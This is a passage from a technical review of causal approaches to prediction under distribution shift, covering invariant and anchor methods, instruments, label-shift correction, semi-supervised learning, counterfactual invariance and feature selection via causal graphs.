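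Zuo and Wang also give conditions under which the problem cannot occur. In a linear causal model with linear predictors, mean shifts change the means of the observed inputs, and added noise changes their covariances. These changes are enough to determine the best set of features if two conditions hold. Any two mean shifts with the same effect on the input means must have the same effect on the mean of Y, and any two additions of noise with the same effect on the input covariances must have the same effect on the covariance between the inputs and Y. Only interventions on unobserved parents can violate these conditions, because an intervention on an observed input changes that input directly.

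Nobody can check these conditions from unlabelled inputs, because they concern effects on Y. Someone who knows that a laboratory has just replaced an instrument has reason to suspect that the noise is on X rather than C₁. A modest number of labelled cases would also distinguish the two here, because noise on C₁, unlike noise on X, raises the variance of Y.

### Two applications

Zuo and Wang first tested EACS on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted a transformed rental count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and treated each day as an environment. The table gives the mean squared errors on days not used for training.

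| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
| EACS | 33.78 |
| Least squares | 35.08 |
| Lasso (least squares with a penalty on large weights) | 35.09 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only features whose relation to the target passes an invariance test, rejected every set of features and so predicted the same average for every hour. The error of EACS was about 4% lower than that of least squares, and the error of the contextual predictor was 13% lower.

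The experiment supports adapting to the environment more clearly than it supports the account of proxies. All four weather variables are plausible causes of bike rentals, and the study doesn't identify any of them as a proxy for a missing cause. EACS did best when it averaged several predictors rather than choosing one. The adaptive methods also had extra information, because a day's average temperature contains information about the season that a single hour's temperature does not.

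The second application was to predict the logarithm of personal income from 1.66 million US census records, with each state and Puerto Rico as an environment. The errors were 0.6134 for the contextual predictor, 0.6140 for EACS, 0.6153 for anchor regression and 0.6165 for least squares. EACS improved on least squares by only 0.4%, and the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between groups of states.

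Both adaptive methods had learned their own summaries of the inputs. When they used a fixed list of averages and proportions instead, EACS had an error of 0.6152 and the contextual predictor had an error of 1.1792. Most of the increase in the contextual predictor's error came from Alaska, whose inputs lay far outside the range of the training states. Least squares had the lowest error there, at 0.78, followed by EACS at 0.89 and the contextual predictor at 24.11. EACS is therefore safer than the contextual predictor for an unusual environment.

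### Hidden confounders

In Zuo and Wang's model, the missing parent is independent of the observed one, so least squares still learns the correct effect of C₂. This is no longer so if the missing parent also affects the observed parents. Let

Y = f(X) + ξ,

where the causal function f gives the effect of the inputs, and ξ has mean zero and contains everything else, including a hidden confounder H. The best prediction on the training distribution is

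E[Y | X = x] = f(x) + E[ξ | X = x].

The last term is zero without confounding, but a hidden confounder H generally makes it nonzero because the inputs carry information about H. The parents-only predictor then differs from the causal function, even if every input is a parent.

More data of the same kind cannot separate the two terms, as a pair of linear models like those of Jakobsen shows. Let X = H + e_X, where H and e_X have variance 1, and compare

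- Y = X + e_Y, where e_Y has variance 3
- Y = 2H + e_Y, where e_Y has variance 1.

If all terms are normal and independent, then in both models X has a variance of 2, Y has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 2. Least squares therefore finds a slope of 1 in both. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 in the first model but has no effect on Y in the second.

### When the causal function is minimax optimal

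Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when the causal function still has the smallest worst-case risk. They consider interventions on the inputs, or on outside variables that affect only the inputs, and assume that ξ keeps its distribution. For any predictor g and any such intervention i, the risk is

E_i[(Y − g(X))²] = E[ξ²] + E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] + 2E_i[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

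When g = f, only the first term remains, so the causal function has the same risk everywhere. Another predictor can do better only if the last term is negative, that is, if it uses the correlation between the inputs and ξ.

Some interventions, such as a randomised trial, make the inputs independent of the hidden confounder. The last term is then zero, and no predictor has a risk below E[ξ²]. If the set of possible environments contains even one such intervention, every predictor has a worst-case risk of at least E[ξ²]. The causal function's worst-case risk is exactly E[ξ²], so it is minimax optimal.

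In the earlier example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, with X = A + H + e_X and Y = X + 2H + e_Y, the causal coefficient is 1 and least squares learns 1.67. The least-squares error is 3.67 in training and rises to 6.33 if somebody assigns X at random with the same variance. The error of the causal coefficient is 5 in both settings.

The result also covers effect features, because Christiansen and colleagues show that some models with effects can be rewritten as models with confounding. In the running example, Y = X₁ + e₁ and X₂ = Y + e₂. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₂ = X₁ + e₁ + e₂, so e₁ acts as a hidden variable that affects both X₂ and Y. Setting X₂ to a constant removes e₁'s effect on X₂. The parents-only predictor, which is the causal function here, is therefore minimax optimal if the possible environments include one where X₂ is constant, even at its old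 average.

The earlier result for linear predictors and extreme inputs also holds under confounding if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction. Bounded shifts that leave the confounding in place meet neither condition, which is why anchor regression could outperform the causal coefficient.

Christiansen and colleagues also limit how far a better predictor can be from the causal function. If g has a worst-case risk no larger than that of f, the risk formula implies

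E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ −2E_i[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most twice the product of the root mean squares of ξ and f(X) − g(X), so the mean squared difference between the two predictors is at most 4 Var(ξ). This bound can be loose. In the example, it is 20, while the mean squared difference between the causal function and the best predictor for shifts of up to √5 is only 0.57 at the largest shift.

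Doing better than the causal function requires knowing which interventions are possible. In the worst case, a predictor that is minimax optimal for one set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function on any subset of them. Christiansen and colleagues show that it can do worse than the causal function on interventions outside the set, even in linear models.

### How instruments identify the causal function

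These theorems are useful only if we can find f. One way is to use an instrument, a variable A that affects the inputs but is otherwise unrelated to the target. For example, a clinic might remind randomly chosen patients to take a drug. The reminders change how many patients take it, and presumably affect their health in no other way.

In the linear case, A is then uncorrelated with ξ. For a single input and an instrument with mean zero, the true coefficient β satisfies E[A(Y − βX)] = 0, and therefore

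β = E[AY] / E[AX].

In the example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is 1 or −1 and both averages equal 1, so the formula gives the causal coefficient of 1. Least squares instead gives E[XY]/E[X²] = 5/3. With several inputs, a common method is two-stage least squares, which first predicts the inputs from the instruments and then regresses the target on those predictions. It requires at least as many instruments as inputs.

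The formula relies on the instrument having no other path to the target. If A also raised Y directly by 0.5, the formula would return 1.5, and we could not detect the mistake from data on A, X and Y.

An instrument with little effect on the inputs also makes the estimate unstable. In a sample of 1,000 cases, chance alone typically produces a covariance of about 0.07 between A and ξ in the example. Dividing by E[AX] = 1 leaves an error of about 0.07, but if A moved X by only 0.1, the error would be about 0.7. Jakobsen notes that the two-stage estimate has no finite mean when there are exactly as many instruments as inputs. Jakobsen and Jonas Peters propose an estimator called PULSE for such cases. It chooses the coefficient that predicts best in the sample among those for which a test finds no correlation between the instruments and the prediction errors. In simulations with weak instruments,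 PULSE often came closer to the true effect than two-stage least squares.

For nonlinear functions, instruments can identify f only where there are training inputs. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if f may be any continuous function and new inputs can fall outside the training range, every predictor's worst-case risk can be arbitrarily far above the best possible. Limiting the slope of f gives a partial guarantee. Suppose the slope is at most K, new inputs lie at most a distance d outside the range, and every possible intervention removes the confounding. Two functions that obey the slope limit and agree in the training range then differ by at most 2dK at the new inputs. A predictor that obeys the limit and matches f in the range therefore has a worst-case risk at most 4d²K² above the best possible. Their method, NILE, makes the stronger assumption that f continues in a straight line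 beyond the training range.

### Too few instruments

When there are fewer instruments than inputs, the data may not identify f at all. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, show that a minimax predictor can still be identifiable. In one of their examples, a single outside variable Z moves two inputs:

X₁ = Z + V₁, X₂ = Z + V₂, Y = X₁ + U.

The hidden terms V₁ and U are correlated, with E[U | V₁, V₂] = V₁. The difference X₁ − X₂ = V₁ − V₂ does not contain Z, so its distribution stays the same however Z changes. We can therefore add any function of this difference to the causal function X₁ without making the errors depend on Z.

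Suppose V₁ and V₂ are independent with variance 1. The best term to add to the causal function is then (X₁ − X₂)/2, the best estimate of V₁ from the difference, which gives the predictor 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂. Excluding the unpredictable part of U, its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal function. This advantage holds for every distribution of Z.

The advantage depends on Z being the only thing that changes. If X₂ shifts by c on its own, this predictor's error rises by c²/4, while the causal function's error stays the same. When there are enough instruments to move the inputs in every direction, they influence every combination of inputs, and the method of Gnecco and colleagues returns the causal function.

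### When the confounder itself changes

Christiansen and colleagues exclude interventions on the hidden confounder, but in practice these may be common. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, give a medical example in which an unrecorded variable A, such as smoking habits or socioeconomic status, affects both current health X and later health Y:

X = β_X A + e_X, Y = αX + β_Y A + e_Y.

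If everyone has the same value of A, the best coefficient of X is the causal effect α. As the variance of A grows, the best coefficient approaches α + β_Y/β_X, because X becomes an almost perfect measurement of A. That coefficient makes the errors independent of A, so even arbitrarily large changes in A don't affect them. The causal coefficient leaves an error of β_Y A + e_Y, which grows without limit as A does.

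A cause of the target can also act as a proxy for another cause that confounds its relationship with the target. If the confounder is what changes, the non-causal part of the first cause's association with the target may be worth keeping.

Anchor regression can protect against bounded changes in A if the training data include A. Oberst and colleagues study the case where the data include only W, a noisy measurement of A. If A is a single variable with variance 1, anchor regression on A protects against changes with a mean square of up to 1 + λ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Using W instead lowers this limit to 1 + λρ, where ρ is the share of W's variance that comes from A. For example, if half of W's variance is noise and λ = 3, the limit falls from 4 to 2.5.

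We generally can't determine ρ from the data on X, Y and W, so we can't tell how much protection we have lost. Two measurements of A with independent noise solve this problem, because they correlate only through A. A modified penalty that uses both recovers the full guarantee, provided that each measurement reflects every direction in which A varies.

### Probabilistic forecasts

So far, the loss has mostly been the squared error of a single predicted value. A weather service or hospital may instead want a probability distribution over outcomes. The natural counterpart of the causal function is then the distribution of Y after somebody sets the inputs to x.

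*Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examines how far the results for squared error carry over to probabilistic forecasts. The results extend well to other losses when the prediction is a single guess. If Y = μ(X) + ε and the noise keeps its distribution, the causal function is minimax optimal over all interventions on the inputs for any suitable loss that depends only on the difference between the guess and the outcome. This includes the loss used to predict a quantile, such as the level that Y exceeds in one case out of ten.

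Forecasts of whole distributions are harder. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss for forecasts that only the true distribution minimises on average. One example is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Henzi and colleagues consider the model

Y = μ(X₁) + σ(X₂)ε,

where ε is normal and the second input controls the spread of Y. They prove that if μ and σ can take every possible value and the inputs can be set to anything, no strictly proper scoring rule gives the causal forecast the same expected score in every environment.

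The reason is similar to that in the earlier income example, where the best guesses stayed correct while the average error rose. If an intervention raises the standard deviation of Y from 2 to 10, the expected logarithmic score of a correct forecast rises by log 5, or about 1.61. The continuous ranked probability score, another common rule, becomes five times as large. The forecast is still the best one available after the inputs have been set, but its risk is not constant. The argument from constant risk to minimax optimality, which worked for the causal function under squared error, therefore fails.

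The score can stay constant under a smaller set of interventions. If σ(x) = exp(γᵀx), the expected logarithmic score depends on the environment only through γᵀE[X]. It therefore stays the same if the interventions leave the average inputs unchanged or shift them only in directions that don't affect the spread. Changes in the variances and correlations of the inputs then don't affect the score, even with hidden confounding.

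Henzi and colleagues use this result in a method called invariant probabilistic prediction (IPP), which minimises the average score over the training environments plus a penalty on the differences between their scores. The penalty makes sense only if the training interventions belong to the smaller set. If the inputs in one environment make Y harder to predict, the correct forecast's score differs between environments, and the penalty pushes the method away from that forecast.

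On a single-cell prediction task like the one used for DRIG, IPP had the smallest worst-case errors and its performance varied least between environments, both when predicting single values and when predicting whole distributions. The comparison used the 50 test environments, out of more than 400, that differed most from the training data, so it measures performance under large shifts rather than typical ones.

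## Predicting a cause from its effects

In an anticausal task, such as inferring a disease from a test result, label shift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X|Y). A predictor trained on the old population therefore needs a correction, even if it estimated the old P(Y|X) perfectly.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, meaning that 90% of ill people test positive and 80% of healthy people test negative. If a share π of the population is ill, Bayes' rule gives

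P(ill | positive) = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)).

At a prevalence of 10%, this is 0.09/0.27, or 33%. At 30%, it is 0.27/0.41, or 66%. The best yes-or-no guess changes too. At 10%, even patients who test positive are probably healthy, so the best rule is to guess that everyone is healthy, which is wrong for 10% of people. At 30%, that rule would be wrong for 30% of people, but following the test would be wrong for only 17%.

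The same correction works for any predictor that outputs accurate probabilities. Let P be the old distribution and P′ the new one. Because P(x|y) is the same in both, dividing Bayes' rule for P′ by Bayes' rule for P gives

P′(y|x) = P(y|x) · [P′(y)/P(y)] · [P(x)/P′(x)].

The last factor is the same for every y, so we can multiply the old probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. For a positive test, this gives 1/3 × 3 = 1 for illness and 2/3 × 7/9 = 0.52 for health before rescaling. Dividing 1 by their sum, 1.52, again gives a 66% probability of illness.

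For this reason, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling P(X|Y) first and constructing P(Y|X) from it. P(X|Y) can also have a simpler shape than P(Y|X). Suppose X is Y plus noise, and Y and the noise are uniformly distributed over intervals of different lengths. The average of X given Y is then a straight line, but the average of Y given X bends, and its shape depends on the distribution of Y.

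### Estimating the new prevalence

A survey may supply the new prevalence. Otherwise we can often estimate it from unlabelled test results. In the example, the share of people who test positive is

q = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.7π,

so π = (q − 0.2)/0.7. If 41% of the new population test positive, the prevalence is 30%. For a predictor with many inputs, its own guesses can take the place of the test results. Each guess depends only on X, so the rate of each kind of error within a class stays the same as long as P(X|Y) does.

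With more classes and more possible results, there is one equation for each result:

P′(x) = Σ_y P(x|y) P′(y).

To solve these equations, Schölkopf and colleagues require that no two distributions of Y produce the same distribution of X. If X and Y take finitely many values, this means the matrix of probabilities P(x|y) must have rank equal to the number of values of Y. A yes-or-no test cannot be used to estimate the separate frequencies of three diseases, because it has fewer possible results than there are diseases. Even a test with many possible results fails if each result is as likely with one disease as with another, since the results then depend only on the combined frequency of those two diseases.

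A weak test makes the prevalence estimate unreliable well before the equations become unsolvable. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance alone shifts q by about 1.6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 turns that into an error of about 2.2 points in the prevalence. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.5, we would divide by 0.05 instead, and the error would be about 32 points.

The correction can also do harm if P(X|Y) has changed. Suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but a new machine has raised the share of healthy people who test positive from 20% to about 36%. Again 41% of people test positive, so the formula wrongly returns a prevalence of 30% and a 66% chance of illness after a positive test. The true chance is 22%, so the uncorrected 33% was closer. Unlabelled results from one yes-or-no test are not enough to distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the test.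 Schölkopf and colleagues sketch ways to do so for numerical effects, but these rely on strong assumptions, such as that the effect is a function of the cause plus normally distributed noise. A small labelled sample would be a more direct check.

### Which mechanism changes

Predictors based on causes and predictors based on effects fail under opposite changes. In the running example, Y = X₁ + e₁ and X₂ = Y + e₂. The table gives each predictor's mean squared error when something raises Y directly by d, and when a new instrument raises the readings of X₂ by c.

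| Change | Cause only, X₁ | All-features, (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Effect only, X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Raising Y by d | 1 + d² | 0.5 + d²/4 | 1 |
| Raising the readings of X₂ by c | 1 | 0.5 + c²/4 | 1 + c² |

The effect-only predictor here is X₂ itself. In training it is less accurate than 2X₂/3, but its error does not depend on how Y is distributed. Either change makes the all-features predictor less accurate, but it remains the most accurate of the three as long as the change is smaller than about 1.41. If d = c, the two changes produce the same distribution of inputs, so we cannot tell from unlabelled data which predictor to trust.

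A vaccine that protects people at every level of exposure acts like the change to Y. It invalidates a predictor based on exposure but does not change the relation between the disease and its symptoms. A treatment that suppresses a symptom invalidates a predictor based on that symptom, while exposure remains as predictive of the disease as before. Whether causes or effects are more robust inputs therefore depends on which mechanism the shift changes.

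In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) base a procedure for designing medical predictors on this distinction. Developers first choose the target, the inputs and the settings in which they will use the model. They then draw a causal graph with extra nodes that mark the variables affected by a change of hospital or period. They choose a method only after checking which stable inputs are available.

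Their opening example is a fictional sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. The input distribution differs there, so the investigators try reweighting the training data, the standard remedy for covariate shift. This doesn't help, because the hospitals use different monitors that would give different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. Correcting for prevalence would also have failed, because the change of monitor alters P(X|Y).

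In another example, the target is a diagnosis of lung cancer, and weight loss is one of its effects. If a health service extends screening to more age groups and to people who have never smoked, it finds some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight. Butler and colleagues represent this as a change to weight loss alone. But wider screening would presumably also lead to more diagnoses among people with the same smoking history and other risk factors. If the target is the diagnosis rather than the disease, the policy also changes the target's mechanism, and a parents-only predictor would need correcting too.

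A single input can contain both stable and unstable effects. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. The disease changes the appearance of the skin, and doctors draw marks around suspicious-looking areas. Marking habits vary between clinics, so a model that relies on the marks may fail at a new one. Developers can remove the marks from the photographs, or train on photographs from several clinics with different habits and penalise features that depend on the clinic. Both methods lose some information, because the marks reflect a doctor's judgement of the lesion.

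Butler and colleagues conclude that a symptom can no longer be used to detect a disease if the shift affects how the disease produces that symptom. The table shows that this conclusion is too strict for small shifts, and they also note that many strategies may work when a shift is weak.

### Why unlabelled inputs can help

The direction of causation also affects semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the unlabelled inputs don't help estimate P(Y|X) in a causal task. They improve our estimate of P(X), but under the independence assumption, P(X) contains no information about the mechanism P(Y|X). For example, we could not learn how patients respond to a drug from more records of doses alone.

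In an anticausal task, the distribution of the inputs is a mixture of the distributions that each class produces:

P(x) = Σ_y P(y) P(x|y).

Suppose a blood marker is usually near 2 in healthy people and near 6 in ill people. Unlabelled measurements then form two humps, and their positions and sizes reveal P(X|Y) and the prevalence. A few labelled patients are enough to show which hump corresponds to ill people.

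Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) quantify this argument in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*. Given m labelled cases from an old environment and n unlabelled cases from a new one, they calculate how fast the excess risk shrinks as m and n grow. Excess risk is the gap between the learned predictor's logarithmic loss and the lowest possible loss in the new environment. In the table, k is the number of input values in the causal task and k′ is the number of classes in the anticausal task. The table omits constant factors.

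| What differs in the new environment | Causal task | Anticausal task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | k/m | (k′ + 1)/(m + n) |
| Distribution of the cause | k/m | 1/n + k′/(m + n) |
| Mechanism | does not vanish | k′/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Both | does not vanish | (k′ + 1)/n |

The number of unlabelled cases, n, does not appear in the causal column. Under label shift (the second row of the anticausal column), a large labelled data set from the old environment makes the last term small, and the remaining 1/n comes from estimating the new class frequencies.

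The last two rows are consistent with the earlier example of the new machine, where unlabelled results could not reveal what had changed. Wu and colleagues assume that the type of each distribution is known and that the mixture can be decomposed in only one way. A mixture of two normal distributions meets these assumptions, except that it does not show which distribution belongs to which class. A yes-or-no test does not meet them, because its share of positive results is a single number that depends on the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity.

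### Evidence on semi-supervised learning

In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues tested their prediction by sorting the data sets from three published comparisons by causal direction and reanalysing the results. They counted a data set as anticausal or confounded if at least one input was an effect of the target or shared an unobserved cause with it.

- In eight benchmark data sets, unlabelled data helped in most of the anticausal or confounded ones but not significantly in the only causal one.
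- In 26 further classification data sets, a method that trains on its own guesses improved accuracy in several anticausal or confounded cases and in none of the three causal ones.
- In 31 regression data sets, unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal cases (p = 0.0156). There was no significant improvement in the nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

With seven data sets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value the two-sided test can produce, so the result is as clear as so few data sets allow. The causal result is weaker evidence, because a test on nine data sets can easily miss a modest benefit. The sorting was also subjective, and Schölkopf and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

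In many real tasks, the inputs include both causes and effects of the target. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) show in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* that, for these tasks, the useful information in unlabelled data is in the distribution of the effects given the causes. For instance, if a symptom is a noisy copy of the disease, learning to predict the symptom from risk factors is almost as good as learning to predict the disease from them.

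Their method, conditional self-learning, first uses the labelled patients to learn how the effects depend on the causes in each class. It then finds the unlabelled patient whose effects best fit one of these relations, assigns that patient to the corresponding class, refits the relation and repeats. With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, it reached 71.9% accuracy on a heart disease data set, compared with 52.6% for logistic regression on the labelled patients alone. On a diabetes data set, the gain was smaller, from 62.6% to 65.9%. It was the only method to beat logistic regression on all five data sets tested, three of which were synthetic. A standard method that ignores causal direction was slightly more accurate than conditional self-learning on heart disease (74.6%) but less accurate than logistic regression on diabetes. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped the roles of causes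 and effects, as their theory predicts.

The result for causal tasks concerns only the estimate of P(Y|X), so unlabelled inputs can still lower the overall risk. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that knowing which inputs are common shows where accuracy matters most. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve can follow it closely where inputs are common.

*Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2019) applies semi-supervised learning to a form of covariate shift in which environments differ only in the distribution of the causes, such as regions with different smoking rates. The relation between causes and effects is therefore the same in every environment, and unlabelled patients from a new region can help to estimate it. Using them reduced classification errors on synthetic data compared with using only labelled cases, with or without reweighting.

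### Counterfactual invariance

An effect such as a text or an image usually reflects other things besides the target. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study how to make a predictor ignore one of them, Z. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had been the same. Counterfactual invariance means that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f:

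f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whatever values z and z′ take.

We cannot check this definition directly, because we never observe the same review written about both a romance and a horror film. Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that we can test on ordinary data, and these conditions differ between the two causal directions.

Predicting a film's star rating Y from review text X is anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Suppose Z is the genre, and 80% of romance reviews but only 40% of horror reviews are favourable. A predictor f that recognises every opinion correctly and ignores genre still gives romances more favourable predictions. Its output depends on genre, but only through the rating. We therefore require f(X) to be independent of Z given Y. If we instead required equal rates of favourable predictions in both genres, and the genres were equally common, the predictor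 would have to misjudge at least 20% of the reviews.

Predicting whether readers will mark a product review as helpful (Y) from its text (X) is a causal task, because readers decide after reading the text. Suppose readers value informative reviews, informativeness is unrelated to sentiment (Z), and book reviews tend to be both more positive and more often marked as helpful. The output f(X) of a predictor that uses only informativeness is then independent of sentiment overall. But among the reviews marked as helpful, uninformative ones are more likely to be about books, and therefore more likely to be positive. Because f(X) depends on Z once we condition on Y, the right condition here is that f(X) is independent of Z without conditioning on Y.

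These conditions apply when a common cause, such as the type of product, links Y and Z. In a causal task, Y and Z may instead be linked only because the data set includes some combinations of them more often than others. The condition given Y then applies again, provided that Z's influence on the text does not affect Y. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, the condition given Y is the fairness criterion called equalised odds, and the unconditional one is demographic parity.

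To test the theory on an anticausal task, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on clothing reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about an artificial Z. With a penalty for violating the condition given Y, changing Z altered only 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the unconditional penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and accuracy was much lower. In an anticausal task with real reviews, the unconditional penalty even made predictions more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

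Counterfactual invariance addresses a different shift from label shift, one in which P(Y) stays the same but the non-causal link between Y and Z changes. Veitch and colleagues prove that, in the anticausal case, the counterfactually invariant predictor that is most accurate in training remains the most accurate of the invariant predictors after such a shift. The same result needs further assumptions in the causal case. The invariant predictor is not always minimax optimal, because it ignores any part of the input that Z influences, even if that part helps predict Y in every environment.

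A predictor can pass both tests without being counterfactually invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a predictor is to counterfactual invariance. Suppose half of all reviews mention delivery, regardless of their sentiment or helpfulness, and a predictor outputs "helpful" when a review is positive or mentions delivery, but not both. It outputs "helpful" for half the reviews in every group, so it passes both tests, but reversing the sentiment of any review reverses the prediction.

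In practice, removing the unwanted link from the training data may work better than penalising the predictor. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) combined texts from two sources. In training, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this ratio. Accuracy for the worst combination of source and label, averaged over three data sets, was 0.57 with standard training and 0.65 after discarding cases until the source no longer predicted the label. Fifteen more elaborate methods scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Discarding cases also reduces the conflict between the two conditions, because if Y and Z are unrelated, a predictor that is independent of Z given Y is also independent of Z overall. The experiment covered only shifts created by resampling, with two sources and two labels.

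### Generative classifiers and anticausal representations

Most neural network classifiers learn P(Y|X) directly, but a generative classifier learns P(X|Y) and applies Bayes' rule, as in the medical test. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from modern image and text generators. For images, they add noise to a picture, use the network to estimate that noise under the assumption of each class, and choose the class with the smallest error. For text, they choose the class under which the language model assigns the passage the highest probability.

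They compared these models with standard classifiers on five benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on data like the training data and then after a shift. Accuracy after the shift is for an unseen hospital in Camelyon17, the worst region in a later period in FMoW, and the worst group in the other benchmarks.

| Data set | Standard, no shift | Generative, no shift | Standard, shift | Generative, shift |
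|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (portraits) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better after every shift, but on CivilComments they scored almost 11 points lower on familiar data. On CelebA, a standard classifier trained on equal numbers from each class came within half a point of the generative one after the shift.

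Li and colleagues attribute these gains to what the networks learn from limited data. A standard classifier can fit most training pictures by using the background, and training then does little to make it learn the shape of the bird. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture. With unlimited data and perfect models, both approaches would arrive at the same P(Y|X). The stability of P(X|Y) under label shift does not explain the gains, because in Waterbirds the background is part of X and its link to the type of bird changes. The image classifiers also had different architectures, so the training objective may not account for the entire gap.

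Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, instead train a network to extract features that are independent of the environment given the label, the same kind of condition that Veitch and colleagues derive for anticausal tasks. Behnam and Wang's penalty enforces this condition only partly because it averages features over the labels before comparing environments, so opposite differences in two classes can cancel out.

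They report 84.4% accuracy on Camelyon17 (their text also gives 87%), compared with 65.5% for the best of ten other methods. The comparison probably overstates the gain, because three of the other methods scored 41% or less on this two-class task, where always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%. Li and colleagues' standard classifier reached 78.3% on the same benchmark, and their generative classifier reached 90.8%.

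## Choosing which features to keep

A parents-only predictor leaves out every effect of the target, including effects whose mechanisms never change. A causal graph can show which effects are safe to keep. When the graph is unknown, data from several environments can partly replace it, but the guarantees are weaker.

### Testing a set of inputs on a graph

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) adds a node E for the environment to the causal graph, with an arrow from E to every variable whose mechanism may change. The mechanism of the target Y stays fixed, so no arrow runs from E to Y. A set of inputs is invariant if Y is independent of E given those inputs. For example, if the environments are hospitals, knowing which hospital a patient is in doesn't improve the prediction once we know these inputs.

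We can read such independences off the graph with a rule called d-separation. Consider every path between E and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable on the path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows on the path point into it. A set of inputs blocks the path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The set contains a variable on the path that is not a collider.
- The path has a collider, and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants.

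A set that blocks every path is invariant. The converse holds if we assume faithfulness, which means the graph implies every independence in the data, so none arises only because two influences happen to cancel out.

Colliders need separate treatment because knowing a common effect makes its causes statistically dependent. In the skin example, sunlight and genetic predisposition are independent in the population, but among people with skin damage, those who got little sun are more likely to have the predisposition.

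The running example has the graph X₁ → Y → X₂. If the environment E affects X₂, the path E → X₂ ← Y is blocked at the collider X₂ unless we use X₂ as an input. The table applies the rule to every set of inputs.

| Inputs | Training error | Invariant if only X₁ shifts | Invariant if only X₂ shifts | Invariant if both shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| X₁ | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
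| X₂ | 0.67 | No | No | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 | Yes | No | No |

If the mechanism of X₂ never changes, keeping X₂ alongside X₁ halves the error and makes the predictor no less safe.

### An effect with a second cause

Suppose Y is the severity of an infection, X₂ is body temperature, and W is the dose of a drug that lowers fever:

X₂ = Y − W + e₂.

We measure the dose W from its training average, set its variance to 1, and assume for now that doctors choose it without regard to the infection. If hospitals differ in their typical dose, the environment affects temperature through the dose, which creates the path E → W → X₂ ← Y. Using temperature as an input opens this path, because temperature is a collider. Adding the dose as an input blocks it again, because the dose is on the path and is not a collider.

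The best predictor from X₁ and X₂ alone is 2X₁/3 + X₂/3. If the average dose changes by d, its mean squared error is 0.67 + d²/9, which is larger than the parents-only error of 1 when d exceeds about 1.73. With the dose W included, the best predictor is (X₁ + X₂ + W)/2, whose error is 0.5 at any dose. The dose is uncorrelated with the infection, so a method that picks features by their correlation with the target would discard the variable that makes temperature safe to use when doses change.

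This no longer works if doctors give more of the drug to patients with worse infections. The graph then also has an arrow from Y to W, which makes W a collider on the path E → W ← Y. Using either W or temperature, a descendant of W, opens this path, so only X₁ is safe.

### Parents, Markov blanket and stable blanket

If the environment doesn't change, the best features to keep are those in the Markov blanket of Y (its parents, its children and its children's other parents), the smallest set that makes all other inputs irrelevant to predicting Y. But the blanket may include effects of Y whose mechanisms change between environments, and then the distribution of Y given the blanket generally changes too.

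In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) define a set between the parents and the Markov blanket, which they call the stable blanket. Given a graph with an environment node, we can find it in three steps:

1. Find the children of Y that the environment affects directly.
2. Remove these children and all their descendants.
3. From the remaining inputs, keep the parents of Y, its children and those children's other parents.

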